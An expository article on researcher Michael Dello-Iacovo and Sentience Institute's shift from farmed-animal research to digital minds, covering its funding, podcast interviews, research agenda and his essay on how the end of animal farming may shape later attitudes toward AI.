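# Michael Dello-Iacovo and Sentience Institute's research priorities on digital minds

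## Dello-Iacovo's role and the institute's move from farmed animals to AI

Michael Dello-Iacovo, a Sydney-based researcher and science communicator, was Strategy Lead and Researcher at Sentience Institute from 2022 to 2024. The institute is a small US think tank that studies how people come to give moral weight to new kinds of beings. Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis founded it in 2017, and at first it worked mainly on farmed animals. It has since turned to "digital minds", meaning AIs that have, or seem to people to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, agency, emotion or sentience.

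The institute took up AI in late 2020, more than a year before it hired Dello-Iacovo. Much of his published work there explained this priority to donors, job applicants and podcast listeners. He also wrote one long essay on how the end of animal farming might affect later moral progress.

By his own account, Dello-Iacovo holds a doctorate in astrogeophysics, with a thesis on using seismic methods in space exploration, especially for mining beyond Earth and deflecting asteroids. His training was not in AI or in psychology, the field of most of his colleagues. He had worked since 2015 on projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good, and was chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia for a year, from 2016 to 2017.

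Dello-Iacovo was on the board of Australia's Animal Justice Party from 2018 to 2022, according to his biography on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as MichaelDello, he wrote that he had stood as a candidate for the party several times and was deputy convener of its New South Wales branch. He had joined because he thought that animal advocates were neglecting work inside political parties, and that a dedicated member of a small party could become senior quickly and gain some influence over its policy.

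Dello-Iacovo was already interested in digital minds in 2021, while he was a doctoral candidate. In an interview that year for the podcast Sentientism, he discussed whether insects, digital minds and aliens could be sentient, and called expanding the moral circle a solid bet for anyone unsure about ethics.

### The terms

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering. The institute first called its new subject "artificial sentience". *Assessing Sentience in Artificial Entities* (Ladak, 2021) explained that the term covers artificial entities capable of positive or negative experiences.

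In his first interview for the Sentience Institute podcast, with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, Dello-Iacovo distinguished "sentience" from "consciousness", terms many people use interchangeably. He said "consciousness" often refers to a stream of thought, while "sentience" refers to wellbeing and suffering. He suggested that some insects might feel pain without having a stream of thought, and that the android Data in *Star Trek* seems to have thoughts without feelings. Metzinger disagreed with this account of consciousness, replying that consciousness has little to do with the capacity for thought. He added that sentience does not require human inner chatter either.

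"Digital mind" is a broader term, and the institute's use of it has varied. In its end-of-year summary for donors, Sentience Institute (2023) included AIs that people merely perceive as having mental faculties, so a chatbot that feels nothing can count if its users think it has a mind. Sentience Institute's *Job listing (closed)* (2023), for a researcher, uses a stricter definition that requires the AI to actually have capacities such as experience and agency. Anthis (2024), in *2024 End of Year Summary*, and Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, define digital minds more loosely, as systems that appear to have mental faculties. The looser definition suits an institute that mostly runs surveys and experiments, since psychologists can measure how people respond to a machine that seems to have a mind without settling whether it feels anything.

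The institute connects farmed animals with AI through the idea of moral circle expansion. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people consider, and it expands when people begin to consider beings they had ignored. In *2020 End of Year Summary*, Anthis (2020) wrote that the institute wanted humanity to end factory farming and then keep widening the circle to wild animals and artificial sentient beings.

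That aim rests on longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key factor in what we should do now. Writers often discuss longtermism in terms of future people, but it can also apply to other beings. Browning and Veit (2022) argued that future animals deserve serious weight because there will probably be very many of them and they are likely to suffer. For a longtermist, a campaign for hens matters for its effects on both the hens and the attitudes of later generations.

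### From farmed animals to digital minds

Moral circle expansion is a very broad subject for a handful of staff, and the founders narrowed the institute's focus to farmed animals when it launched in 2017. In *2021 End of Year Summary*, Ladak (2021) explained this choice in the usual terms of effective altruism: the problem was important, progress on it was possible, and too few people were working on it.

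In 2020, just before the change, the institute published a paper on why changing institutions usually does more for farmed animals than persuading individual consumers, and an experiment on how hearing about plant-based and cultured meat affects people's views of animal farming. It also published historical studies of the US movements against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. The prisoners' rights movement interested Anthis because, like animal advocacy, it depends mainly on allies campaigning for others. AI came up mostly among the unfinished projects, where Anthis listed a nearly complete literature review on the moral consideration of artificial entities.

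In late 2020 the institute formally added artificial sentience as a second focus, but Ladak said that its work on farmed animals would continue. Sentience Institute (2022) described digital minds research as its main focus for that year, though it was still running a survey on animal farming and had just published an experiment with 1,520 participants on the effects of welfare reforms. By the end of 2023, earmarked donations funded its remaining projects on factory farming, and the institute was describing factory farming as its focus "before 2021".

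The change was gradual, and people date it differently. Dello-Iacovo told podcast listeners in 2022 that the institute had pivoted "over the past several years", although the period was about a year and a half. His phrase may fairly describe the founders' interests, which had included artificial beings for longer than the research programme had.

In 2021, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked the institute why it had moved to AI when it did. Ali Ladak, a researcher at the institute who posts as Ali, partly explained why it had not started with AI. In 2017, the founders doubted that they could raise much money for artificial sentience. A new institute could be useful immediately in farmed-animal advocacy and food technology, which were growing fast and full of uncertainty. People kept discussing studies that nobody carried out, such as histories of comparable social movements and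 a nationally representative survey.

According to the rest of the answer, research on farmed animals had grown quickly by 2021, with Animal Charity Evaluators, Faunalytics and Rethink Priorities all active, and other groups were developing the study of wild animals' welfare. In Ladak's view, virtually no organisation had emerged to build a research field around artificial sentience, and Sentience Institute seemed well placed to do it.

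This is mostly an argument about where a small organisation can add something. It does not depend on any advance in AI, and Ladak wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The more fundamental premise is in the 2021 summary, where Ladak wrote that there are compelling arguments that artificial sentience will be much more common than biological sentience in the far future. Without something like that premise, a lack of other researchers would not be enough reason to work on the topic. The remark about the founders' doubts also calls for a little caution, because Ladak refers to the founders as "they" and seems to be reporting their reasoning second-hand.

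In the same reply, Ladak acknowledged that the institute's growing interest in artificial sentience had added to the uncertainty about its funding. The institute already did not fit neatly into either animal advocacy or longtermism, two causes with largely separate funders.

### The 2022 vacancy

Until 2022 the institute had hired only researchers. Early that year it published Sentience Institute's *Generalist* advertisement, with a deadline of 20 February, for someone to take on the work that had accumulated around the research. The possible duties included:

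- writing grant applications and other fundraising
- recruiting staff and keeping to local employment law
- finding guests for the podcast and interviewing them
- running the newsletter, website and social media accounts
- coordinating research projects so that they served the institute's long-term aims
- speaking at events, and doing some research and blog writing

The job was remote, could start as early as April and paid $45,000 to $60,000, with room to go higher. Applicants needed experience in communications, operations, management or administration. Familiarity with effective altruism, the farmed animal movement and artificial sentience was welcome but optional. The institute left the job title open, with examples ranging from Operations Manager to Executive Director.

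Dello-Iacovo probably filled this post. His experience fits, as he had run a charity, sat on a party's board and hosted a podcast, *Morality is Hard*. The dates also fit, because he was introducing himself as Strategy Lead and Researcher by the time of the Metzinger interview. That was probably recorded in about June 2022, since Metzinger mentions a conference coming up in July and a week of press calls about LaMDA, the Google language model that one of the company's engineers had declared sentient. The institute's advertisements are weaker evidence. They show that its staff were in the US and the UK in early 2022, and that it also had someone in Australia by 2023.

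The match between Dello-Iacovo and the generalist position is still an inference. The institute reported that it hired one of 108 applicants for that position but did not name the person. In the same round, it hired two researchers from 98 applicants. Both vacancies used the same form, and Dello-Iacovo's title included the word "Researcher", so he could conceivably have been one of those two. His forum announcement says only that he "just took a job" with the institute and gives the title. However, his later work looks much more like the generalist's listed duties than like the work of the institute's psychologists.

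### What carries Dello-Iacovo's name

The public record of his two years is short:

| Work | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, from episode 18 | from mid-2022 | Interviews, as host |
| 2022 end-of-year summary | November 2022 | Report and appeal to donors |
| *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* | December 2022 | Signed essay |
| Researcher advertisement | 2023 | Recruitment notice |
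| 2023 end-of-year summary | November 2023 | Report and appeal to donors |

Only the essay, *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (Dello-Iacovo, 2022), is plainly a statement of his own views. He writes in the first person about how the arguments shifted his opinion, although Anthis edited the piece and other researchers commented on drafts. The essay is about farmed animals, even though it was published after digital minds had become the institute's main focus, and it treats AI as one of the things that the end of animal farming might affect.

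Dello-Iacovo posted the two summaries and the advertisement on the forum under his own account, and the 2023 summary directs donors' questions to his address. But they use "we" and report what the whole staff had done, so a claim in them about the importance of digital minds is the institute's claim, which he presented and presumably agreed with. He also took over from Jamie Harris as host of the podcast, and later wrote that he had presented six episodes. He asked the questions, but most of the arguments are the guests'.

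Colleagues wrote the research, and the forum's list of posts about *Sentience Institute* reflects this. Janet Pauketat posted the results of the institute's survey on AI, Katerina Manoli posted a review of how moral attitudes carry over between people's interactions with AIs and with humans, and Ladak posted the piece on assessing sentience. Dello-Iacovo's posts there are the essay and the 2023 summary.

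His influence on strategy, the first word of his title, is harder to see from outside. The institute had advertised for a generalist willing to make major decisions collaboratively with the rest of the staff, and he may well have had a say in, for example, how quickly the animal work shrank. The summaries do not attribute such decisions to anyone, or record who organised the calls that the institute began hosting in July 2022 for groups working on digital minds. "Connecting with the research community" was, however, on the generalist's list.

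### After 2024

Dello-Iacovo seems to have left around April 2024. In a funding request on Manifund that summer, he wrote that he had spent his "newfound time" over the previous two months on his YouTube channel. He had just renamed it from *Vegan Space Scientist* to *Space Science Guy*, partly because his videos were no longer mainly about veganism and partly because he worried that the old name put viewers off. He asked for A$35,000 (about US$23,300) to work on the channel full-time for six months and bring effective altruism and longtermism to people who had come for the space science, but the request raised no money.

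Dello-Iacovo continued to cover artificial sentience. One video discussed a computing system that the company FinalSpark had built from brain organoids, small clusters of living human brain cells grown in a laboratory. One of the company's founders watched it, and Dello-Iacovo thought this might be the channel's most consequential single view if it changed the founder's mind at all. The channel had 1,785 subscribers at the time.

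The institute kept the research priorities it had set before Dello-Iacovo joined, and Pauketat's January 2026 summary is still about the rise of digital minds. In 2024, Dello-Iacovo gave $600 through Manifund towards a conference on AI, animals and digital minds planned for the following year. He explained that the overlap between AI and animals "seems highly neglected" and that he trusted the organiser, Constance Li, to deliver. The conference took place in London and New York in 2025, according to *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025), a review of that year's work in the field.

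## The case for funding research on digital minds

### The appeal to donors

In the summary that Dello-Iacovo posted, Sentience Institute (2022) made the case in effective altruism's usual terms. It called digital minds a cause that was extremely large in scale, highly neglected and tractable (further work could make progress). It also told donors that the work was urgent.

Most of the detail was about why the research was urgent. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and language models such as Google's PaLM had improved quickly that year. AI sentience had also been in the news, first when OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and then with the LaMDA affair. These events showed that AI was advancing and that people had begun to wonder about its inner life, but they were not evidence that sentient AI was close.

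The institute mostly referred readers to an older blog post for the argument about scale. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, later gave a fuller version. (Bradford Saad had joined the institute in 2022.) If conscious AIs are useful, companies will have a reason to make them. Software is easy to copy, so their numbers could grow very fast, and electronic hardware is so much faster than neurons that one digital mind might live through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. The three philosophers accept that the argument could fail at an early step, because digital minds are impossible on some theories of consciousness, and the designs that produce consciousness may have no commercial value.

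Some estimates put the far future's population at 10^54 to 10^58 individuals, most of them digital. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) considered the argument for such numbers underdeveloped and very sensitive to speculative assumptions.

The institute planned to publish a "cause profile" in 2023, making the full case that digital minds deserve effective altruists' time and money. It does not seem to have done so. A year after making this plan, it listed only a summary of key questions about digital minds, a research agenda that does not compare the cause with others (Sentience Institute, 2023).

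The nearest thing to a cause profile is *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* (2024), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours agreed with the institute that the subject is neglected. It counted perhaps a few dozen people focused on the most important questions and knew of little dedicated funding. It was less sure that the subject is tractable, because it depends partly on problems in the philosophy of mind that decades of work have not settled. When it announced the profile, 80,000 Hours said it did not rank the issue among its top problems, but thought the work might be competitive with them for people well suited to it.

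By the end of 2023, the institute had changed its appeal for funding. Its 2022 summary had come out five days before ChatGPT. In the next one, the institute said little about how its cause compared with others, and asked what the next "ChatGPT moment" would be and how people and AIs could interact without harm. It also wrote that researchers usually start collecting opinion data once an issue is in the public spotlight, and that it had started earlier. This claim is smaller than the one about scale but easier to defend, since nobody can now collect opinions from before ChatGPT.

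### The five questions

The institute's co-founder, Anthis, set out the agenda in *Key Questions for Digital Minds* (March 2023), which divided the field into five questions. Anthis thanked 17 people for feedback, including Dello-Iacovo.

Anthis began by asking which digital minds will exist in the near and distant future. This forecast matters for safety because different minds may need different methods of control. An AI that understands language well might learn what people want from their instructions and feedback, while one that pursues goals effectively but understands little language might need firmer constraints built in.

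The next question is how humans will react to digital minds. They might invest more in AI, turn against it, or campaign on its behalf. Anthis drew on mind perception theory, a branch of psychology that separates agency (the capacity to plan and act) from experience (the capacity to feel). People tend to hold a being responsible if they see agency in it, and to think it can be wronged if they see experience in it. An AI that seems able to act but not to feel could therefore frighten people without gaining their sympathy. Most of the institute's own studies address this question of human reactions.

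The third question is about the philosophical nature of digital minds, including whether they can be conscious and what would give them moral standing. Anthis claimed that bringing AIs into the moral circle could reduce conflict with humans and the risk of extinction. Mogensen and colleagues argued that moral consideration for advanced AIs strengthens the case for developing them slowly, but could also make them harder to keep safe, since some safety techniques would be wrong to use on a conscious being.

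Anthis then asked how digital minds will interact and what society will result. Much social theory assumes that individuals cannot duplicate themselves or read each other's minds. A voting system fails if a voter can make a thousand copies of itself overnight, and bargaining changes if each side can inspect the other's source code. The last question, which strategies would help, depends on the answers to the other four.

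Dello-Iacovo recruited for this agenda by posting an advertisement for a researcher. In it, Sentience Institute (2023) repeated the agenda's questions almost word for word, adding "moral worth" to the third. The institute offered $50,000 to $65,000 and was especially interested in sociology, economics and the study of how people interact with computers, because its staff were mainly psychologists. Animal issues would not be a key focus of the job.

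### Budgets and goals

All this was a lot to do on a very small budget. The summaries give spending up to November of each year, and the dollar amounts below are calculated from their percentages. The full-year figures come from tax filings collected in Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by November | $154,362 | $227,762 |
| Research | about $131,200 (85%) | about $166,300 (73%) |
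| Outreach | about $15,400 (10%) | about $11,400 (5%) |
| Administration | about $7,700 (5%) | about $50,100 (22%) |
| Fundraising goal, November to January | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Full-year spending | $171,641 | $264,043 |
| Full-year revenue | $210,779 | $188,945 |
| Net assets at year-end | $310,867 | $349,145 |

Administrative spending appears to have grown more than sixfold, but some of the increase may reflect a change in how the institute recorded its costs. In 2022 the institute described administrative costs as expenses such as insurance, software and a virtual office. In 2023 it said that staff time made up most of the cost in every category.

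The institute sent out its 2022 appeal in the month that FTX collapsed. The cryptocurrency exchange had been one of the two largest funders of effective altruism, and the institute wrote that it and many similar groups were now "scrambling for funding". It expected substantially less money in the coming months, but the gifts it received held steady, at about $188,000 in 2022 and $189,000 in 2023, and it had reserves worth well over a year's spending.

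Gifts fell by three quarters in 2024, to $46,641. The institute spent $164,090 that year, and its net assets rose to $378,582 only because its investments gained about $140,000. The filings do not explain the drop in gifts. Dello-Iacovo had left by about April, and competition for money had grown. In its 2023 summary, the institute had already warned donors about the many new AI organisations trying to raise funds.

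The filings don't show whether the institute met its two goals, because they cover calendar years and each appeal ran from November to January. Based on the annual figures, the institute could easily have met the $90,000 goal, but the $150,000 goal looks doubtful. To reach it, the institute would have needed more than $103,000 in the last two months of 2023, over half of that year's total, even if every 2024 gift had arrived in January.

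The institute mainly argued that it needed more money because it was turning away good applicants. It said that each of its two hiring rounds in early 2022 had at least five more applicants it would have been "thrilled to hire". In early 2023 it had 119 applicants for a researcher position and again turned down several it could have hired with more funding. It told donors in 2022 that each $75,000 beyond its goal would let it hire at least two or three top researchers. But at the salaries it advertised the following year, $75,000 would have paid for little more than one.

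Sentience Institute's position between two causes may have mattered more than how much money it asked for. According to the EA Forum's entry on the institute, it had received $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. According to the notes to an earlier version of the entry, *Sentience Institute*, the $80,000 came from an animal welfare fund that made its grants in 2017 and 2018, before the institute moved to AI.

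### Research first, or a moratorium now

Anthis's tentative answer to the question about strategy was that research should come before public campaigns. First impressions can stick, as they did with nuclear energy and genetically modified food, and the field was so young that a few more studies might change which message looked best. Anthis gave a moratorium on digital consciousness as an example of a goal to examine before promoting it. But Anthis added that "Delay should not be too long", because worse ideas might take hold in the meantime.

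Seven months earlier, Dello-Iacovo had interviewed the best-known advocate of such a moratorium. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Metzinger argued that nobody knows whether machines can be conscious or can rule out that they soon will be. If they became conscious, suffering minds could be copied in large numbers. He thought it plainly wrong to take such a large risk while knowing so little. He also knew of at least four groups that had more or less openly said they would create artificial consciousness if they could.

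Metzinger's proposed moratorium would not cover ordinary machine learning. Funders would stop paying for projects that aim at artificial consciousness or knowingly risk it, and would put more money into consciousness research and a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware. The ban could end before the proposed 30 years if, for example, scientists found a necessary condition for consciousness and could rule out consciousness in systems that lacked it. He said a ban in only one or two regions would still be worthwhile if it showed others that high ethical standards and profits can go together.

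Dello-Iacovo said it seemed "like a no brainer" to wait until people know more instead of knowingly pursuing artificial sentience. He hoped artificial sentience might be easier to stop than factory farming, which is already established. Based on his experience as a political candidate, he thought politicians would follow voters, so advocates would have to persuade the public first. He was somewhat encouraged by Sentience Institute's finding that a majority of Americans supported a ban.

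He also pressed Metzinger on whether claiming that an AI is sentient when it is not, or predicting sentient AI within a few years when it fails to arrive, could be "a bit like crying wolf" and leave the public more sceptical later. Metzinger first replied that animals are suffering on a vast scale and that "this has priority because this is really happening right now". He then conceded that the public might well tire of ten years of alarm if nothing happened. But he did not think this was a rational argument for silence, because progress can be slow for decades and then accelerate suddenly when separate discoveries combine.

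Dello-Iacovo later asked whether even discussing a moratorium might excite people about artificial sentience and speed up its development. Metzinger thought this "could really happen" and suggested that some research on suffering might have to stay unpublished.

Metzinger did not expect governments to act on his proposal and described it as a signpost for a more systematic discussion. He cited the philosopher Hilary Putnam's warning from the 1960s that rational debate would become almost impossible once robots were demanding civil rights, and suggested that experts hold the discussion early and somewhat away from the public. Anthis could have agreed with most of this, but the two differed over whether to name a policy before the research was done.

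The institute did not strictly follow its own rule, either. During the burst of media interest after ChatGPT, Anthis published an opinion piece in *The Hill*, "We Need an AI Rights Movement". Mogensen and colleagues still considered the moratorium a relatively neglected research topic and asked for concrete proposals that laboratories and lawmakers might accept.

### The other interviews and the calls between organisations

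Sentience Institute's episode list has five guests after Metzinger, which fits Dello-Iacovo's later count of six episodes. Together they covered much of the agenda:

- Kurt Gray, a psychologist, discussed how people perceive minds in robots. We cannot know what it is like to be a bat, he said, but a bat is at least a mammal, and an AI is further from us still.
- David Gunkel, a philosopher, argued that robot rights would not be a copy of human rights, though the two might overlap.
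- Matti Wilks, a psychologist, thought that people probably learn from others to favour their own species, but stressed that the research was at a very early stage.
- Raphaël Millière, a philosopher, said that more human-like AI would need to learn by interacting with the world, as people do, and not only from passive data.
- Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, proposed that companies that create sentient machines should make the sentience obvious, so that users respond with appropriate emotions.

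Sentience Institute held calls between organisations to help turn scattered researchers into a field. The first was on 7 July 2022, and the institute expected to hold two a year with groups including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the AI institute Mila in Montreal. After the second, on 5 January 2023, it began to reconsider the calls because interest had declined since the fall of FTX. That April it tried a different format, a research workshop where the psychologist Yochanan Bigman presented work on attitudes towards AI to academics and independent researchers.

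### Doubts about the priority

Metzinger's remark about animals was awkward for an institute that had just shifted its focus away from them. Birnbaum quantified the comparison by citing a 2019 estimate from the research group Rethink Priorities that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life, but nobody can produce a similar estimate for digital minds.

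People usually reply that timing matters more for AI. Factory farming became entrenched before many people had thought seriously about it, and they might have rejected it if someone had proposed it from scratch. Birnbaum found this plausible but noted that moral concern often collapses once it requires sacrifice. If so, good attitudes formed early may not last once digital minds become profitable, and changing companies' incentives would do more than changing opinions.

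Another doubt is that the central questions are too hard. Mogensen and colleagues answered that researchers do not have to solve the mind–body problem, since even a modest reduction in uncertainty about which systems are conscious could be very valuable. Engineers can also avoid some of the hard cases by building AIs that have either all the proposed indicators of consciousness or none, but only if companies are willing to design them that way. The institute's surveys avoid the difficulty by measuring what people believe about AI, so they cannot show which AIs need protection.

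The objection that has gained the most force since 2022 is that later AI could do this research faster and better. In June 2026, Will, Mitch and colleagues reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI designing its own successor by the end of 2028 at around 60%. Birnbaum replied that digital minds might arrive before AI that can solve the problem, and that people would still need a reason to trust the AI's solution and may have to do much of the work themselves to get one. Both replies are better arguments for near-term work on actual systems and policies than for deep theory about the far future, which later researchers could probably rediscover.

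### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Funding for the field grew after Dello-Iacovo left. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. The consortium offered research fellowships, support for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. *Digital Minds in 2025* described this as the first large-scale funding call for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The review also noted that Good Ventures, a major foundation, now appeared open to supporting such work.

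According to a notice on Granted AI, a website that collects grant notices, Longview Philanthropy still had about $2.5 million worth of vetted projects without funding after its first round. A second round closed on 24 July 2026. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) described typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and stated a preference for rigorous, open-minded work over advocacy for one viewpoint. zdgroff's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) asked for more research on what it would mean for an AI to experience something as good or bad, and on how society should respond to AIs that have moral status or seem to.

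In January 2026, Birnbaum estimated that the digital minds field had fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding in the low millions of dollars, compared with a few thousand researchers and a few hundred million dollars for AI safety.

There is no public sign that Sentience Institute received any of the new money. Longview's call does not name grantees, the entry on the institute in *Digital Minds in 2025* covers only its blog posts and press coverage, and the latest filing on Siviq's page is for 2024, before the Consortium opened. The institute would have been a reasonable candidate, since the 2026 call includes public opinion tracking, which the institute has done since 2021. It was still active in early 2026, when the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reported that a leading conference on human–computer interaction had accepted two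 of the institute's papers.

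## Dello-Iacovo's argument about how moral change reaches AI

In his one signed essay for the institute, *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories*, Dello-Iacovo asked whether the way animal farming ends will affect how people later treat other beings, including sentient AIs. He thought a society that gave up meat out of concern for animals would probably treat wild animals and AIs better than one that gave it up only because other food was cheaper.

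His argument has four main steps:

1. Animal farming could end mainly through changed values or mainly through better technology, and technology seems to be ahead.
2. Advocates have some power to change which of these leads.
3. Concern for farmed animals tends to spread to other beings, so changed values should have better side effects than new products.
4. Powerful AI may make the values of its time permanent, so attitudes at that moment could matter for a very long time.

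Dello-Iacovo concluded that the arguments had "slightly updated" him towards preferring the social route and towards thinking that the choice of route is an important strategic question.

### Values or technology

Dello-Iacovo counts an event as driven mainly by social change if removing half of the social actions behind it would be more likely to prevent it than removing half of the technological ones. He admits that this test is imprecise.

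Dello-Iacovo calls his view that technology is leading an "overall impression". In a 2018 Gallup poll, 5% of American adults called themselves vegetarian, about the same as in 1999, while US sales of plant-based products grew twice as fast as food sales overall in 2021. Opinion polls are mixed. In one, 47% of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but Rethink Priorities found only 16% to 20% support with different wording, and 8% when it told people they would have to explain their answer. Dello-Iacovo also concedes that meat grown from animal cells may never become cheap, or that most people may not want it.

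Sentience Institute's own polling offers little evidence that either route is advancing. Its October 2021 survey of 1,532 US adults found no significant change since 2017 in opposition to animal farming. Support for alternatives to animal products had fallen, but not significantly.

Dello-Iacovo cites the abolition of slavery as evidence that advocates can change the course of moral progress. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition might have come decades or centuries later without the Quakers. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that industrialisation instead ended British slavery by making it unprofitable. Against this, Dello-Iacovo notes that the number of slaves and the output per slave were still rising at abolition, and that by one estimate ending slavery cost Britain 5% of its GDP. If these figures are right, people gave up a profitable practice largely for moral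 reasons.

### Rubber banding and value lock-in

A moral gain may not last. Dello-Iacovo calls this "rubber banding", an idea he credits to Anthis, and describes two kinds. In "position" rubber banding, the gain itself disappears, as when an industry backlash returns hens to cages six years after a successful campaign. In "slope" rubber banding, the gain survives but further progress returns to its old pace, as when the hens stay out of cages but campaigns inspired by their case fail in other countries.

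An example with invented numbers, not from the essay, shows how much it matters whether a gain lasts. Suppose a gain starts in year 3 and peaks at 3 units above what would otherwise have happened. If it rises and falls steadily and is gone by year 9, its total value is the area of a triangle, ½ × 6 × 3 = 9 unit-years. If it instead climbs steadily to 3 units in year 6 and stays there, it yields 4.5 unit-years during the climb and 3 more every year after that, for a total of 4.5 + (94 × 3) = 286.5 unit-years by year 100.

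Dello-Iacovo suspects that complete reversals are uncommon, since most extensions of the vote have lasted. But he adds that people remember the victories that survived, and gives two possible counterexamples: the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and the effect of Iran's 1979 revolution on women's rights. If reversals are a serious risk, he thinks advocates should write their gains into law while they have support.

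He treats such laws as a mild form of value lock-in, where prevailing values become hard or impossible to change. New technology is a stronger form, because people rarely forget an invention. In the most extreme case, which comes from his own field of space, self-replicating probes could carry animal farming, or ecosystems full of suffering wild animals, to other star systems, where nobody on Earth could then intervene.

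### How the end of farming could affect AI

AI could also lock in values. Dello-Iacovo suggests that if changed values end animal farming before powerful AI arrives, people may build AI that reflects a wider concern for animals and for sentience in general. If powerful AI comes first, it will take its values from people who still farm animals, and may make farming more efficient. Both cases assume that the AI shares its makers' values. A misaligned AI pursuing some arbitrary goal might make the history of farming irrelevant.

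The other link is people's own attitudes. Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, define moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviours from one setting to another. Dello-Iacovo, whom they thank for feedback, had already relied on the idea in his essay. He expected that better attitudes towards farmed animals would widen the moral circle generally, but that a new product would do so only in particular circumstances. For example, cars replaced working horses without persuading people that using horses was wrong.

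He also worried that if a tastier and cheaper substitute ends factory farming, people may learn to wait for technology to solve the next moral problem, and that the mistreatment of AIs may have no such solution.

Dello-Iacovo thought that some social campaigns might do no better than technology, such as those that appeal to health, or to the environment for one's children's sake. He cites a survey in which 68% of current vegetarians and vegans gave animal protection as a motive, compared with 27% of former ones. This is weak evidence that ethical motives last longer, because current vegetarians and vegans were also more likely to mention health and the environment. Even an ethical message could make people less willing to help wild animals suffering from natural causes, if it teaches them to "leave animals alone".

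### The case for speed

Dello-Iacovo himself raises the best argument for the technological route, which is that it may be faster. If good substitutes end animal farming first, powerful AI will at least arrive in a world that no longer farms animals. A month before the essay came out, Sentience Institute described the choice to donors as one between a better precedent and faster progress before lock-in.

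Technology might even improve people's values. Dello-Iacovo cites experiments that found that eating animal products leads people to attribute less of a mind to animals. People who no longer ate animals would have less reason to think this way, and might find it easier to care about animals.

How much speed matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. Dello-Iacovo mentions predictions that animal farming will end by 2035 or by 2100. If powerful AI comes before 2035, probably neither technology nor social change will have ended farming, and the outcome will depend on how far attitudes have moved by then. If it comes very late, both may have had enough time. Speed is decisive only if AI arrives after technology would have ended farming but before social change would have.

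### A reader's objections

A reader of the forum version praised the essay but questioned how the end of factory farming could set a precedent for the whole world, since people do not choose their diets by thinking about the decline of whale oil, and humanity does not follow precedent as a court does. This is a good objection to the essay's language about precedent, but spillover only requires that individuals who come to care about one kind of being then find it easier to care about another.

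The reader also doubted that a single number can capture moral value, and called the rubber-banding graphs "thinking tools at best". This seems right. The graphs show why permanence matters, but an advocate cannot use them to predict whether a particular reform will last.

The last objection was that social and technological change are too entangled to separate. Someone may stop eating meat both because they feel sorry for pigs and because the substitutes have improved. Dello-Iacovo's test of removing half of the actions doesn't solve this, since it requires first deciding which actions are social. He replied that he had not had time to write a proper response but would try to take the feedback into account in future work.

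### Experiments on attitudes to farming

The institute had already run an experiment on whether news about food technology changes attitudes. In *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, Harris (2020) randomly assigned US adults to read one of four short articles and obtained 1,502 valid responses. Two articles were about new technology: cultured meat and plant-based products that closely imitate meat. The two control articles were about simpler plant-based food and using phone data to prevent traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions on topics such as banning slaughterhouses or joining a protest.

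Those who read about the new technologies were 0.17 points less opposed to animal farming on a five-point scale. Dello-Iacovo suggested that the news might make the end of animal farming seem inevitable, so people feel less need to act. Anthis concluded that advocates should be careful about how they promote vegan food, but need not stop.

The result gives the social route only limited support. Harris found that the articles had no significant effect on speciesism (giving some animals less moral weight because of their species) or on the mental capacities people attributed to animals. The articles seem to have reduced support for action without making people think less of animals. The study also provides little evidence about a society that has lived without meat for a generation.

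Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) later tested whether news of reforms, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, builds support for further change or makes people complacent. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, they randomly assigned 1,520 participants to read about current farming practices, welfare reforms or an unrelated topic. The table shows the difference between two groups' average opposition to animal farming, in standard deviations (*d*). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

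| Comparison | *d* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Current farming vs unrelated topic | 0.17 | Yes |
| Welfare reforms vs current farming | −0.07 | No |
| Welfare reforms vs unrelated topic | 0.10 | No |

Reading about current farming therefore slightly increased opposition, while reading about reforms had no clear effect. Participants in this experiment and the earlier one weren't asked about AI, so the results are evidence about how attitudes to farming change but don't test the essay's claim about spillover to AIs.

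### Does concern for animals spread to AIs?

The most direct evidence on this comes from the 2021 wave of the AIMS survey, the institute's national poll on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) found that people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to sentient AIs. Being vegan also predicted more concern for AIs. Dello-Iacovo edited the report six months before his essay appeared.

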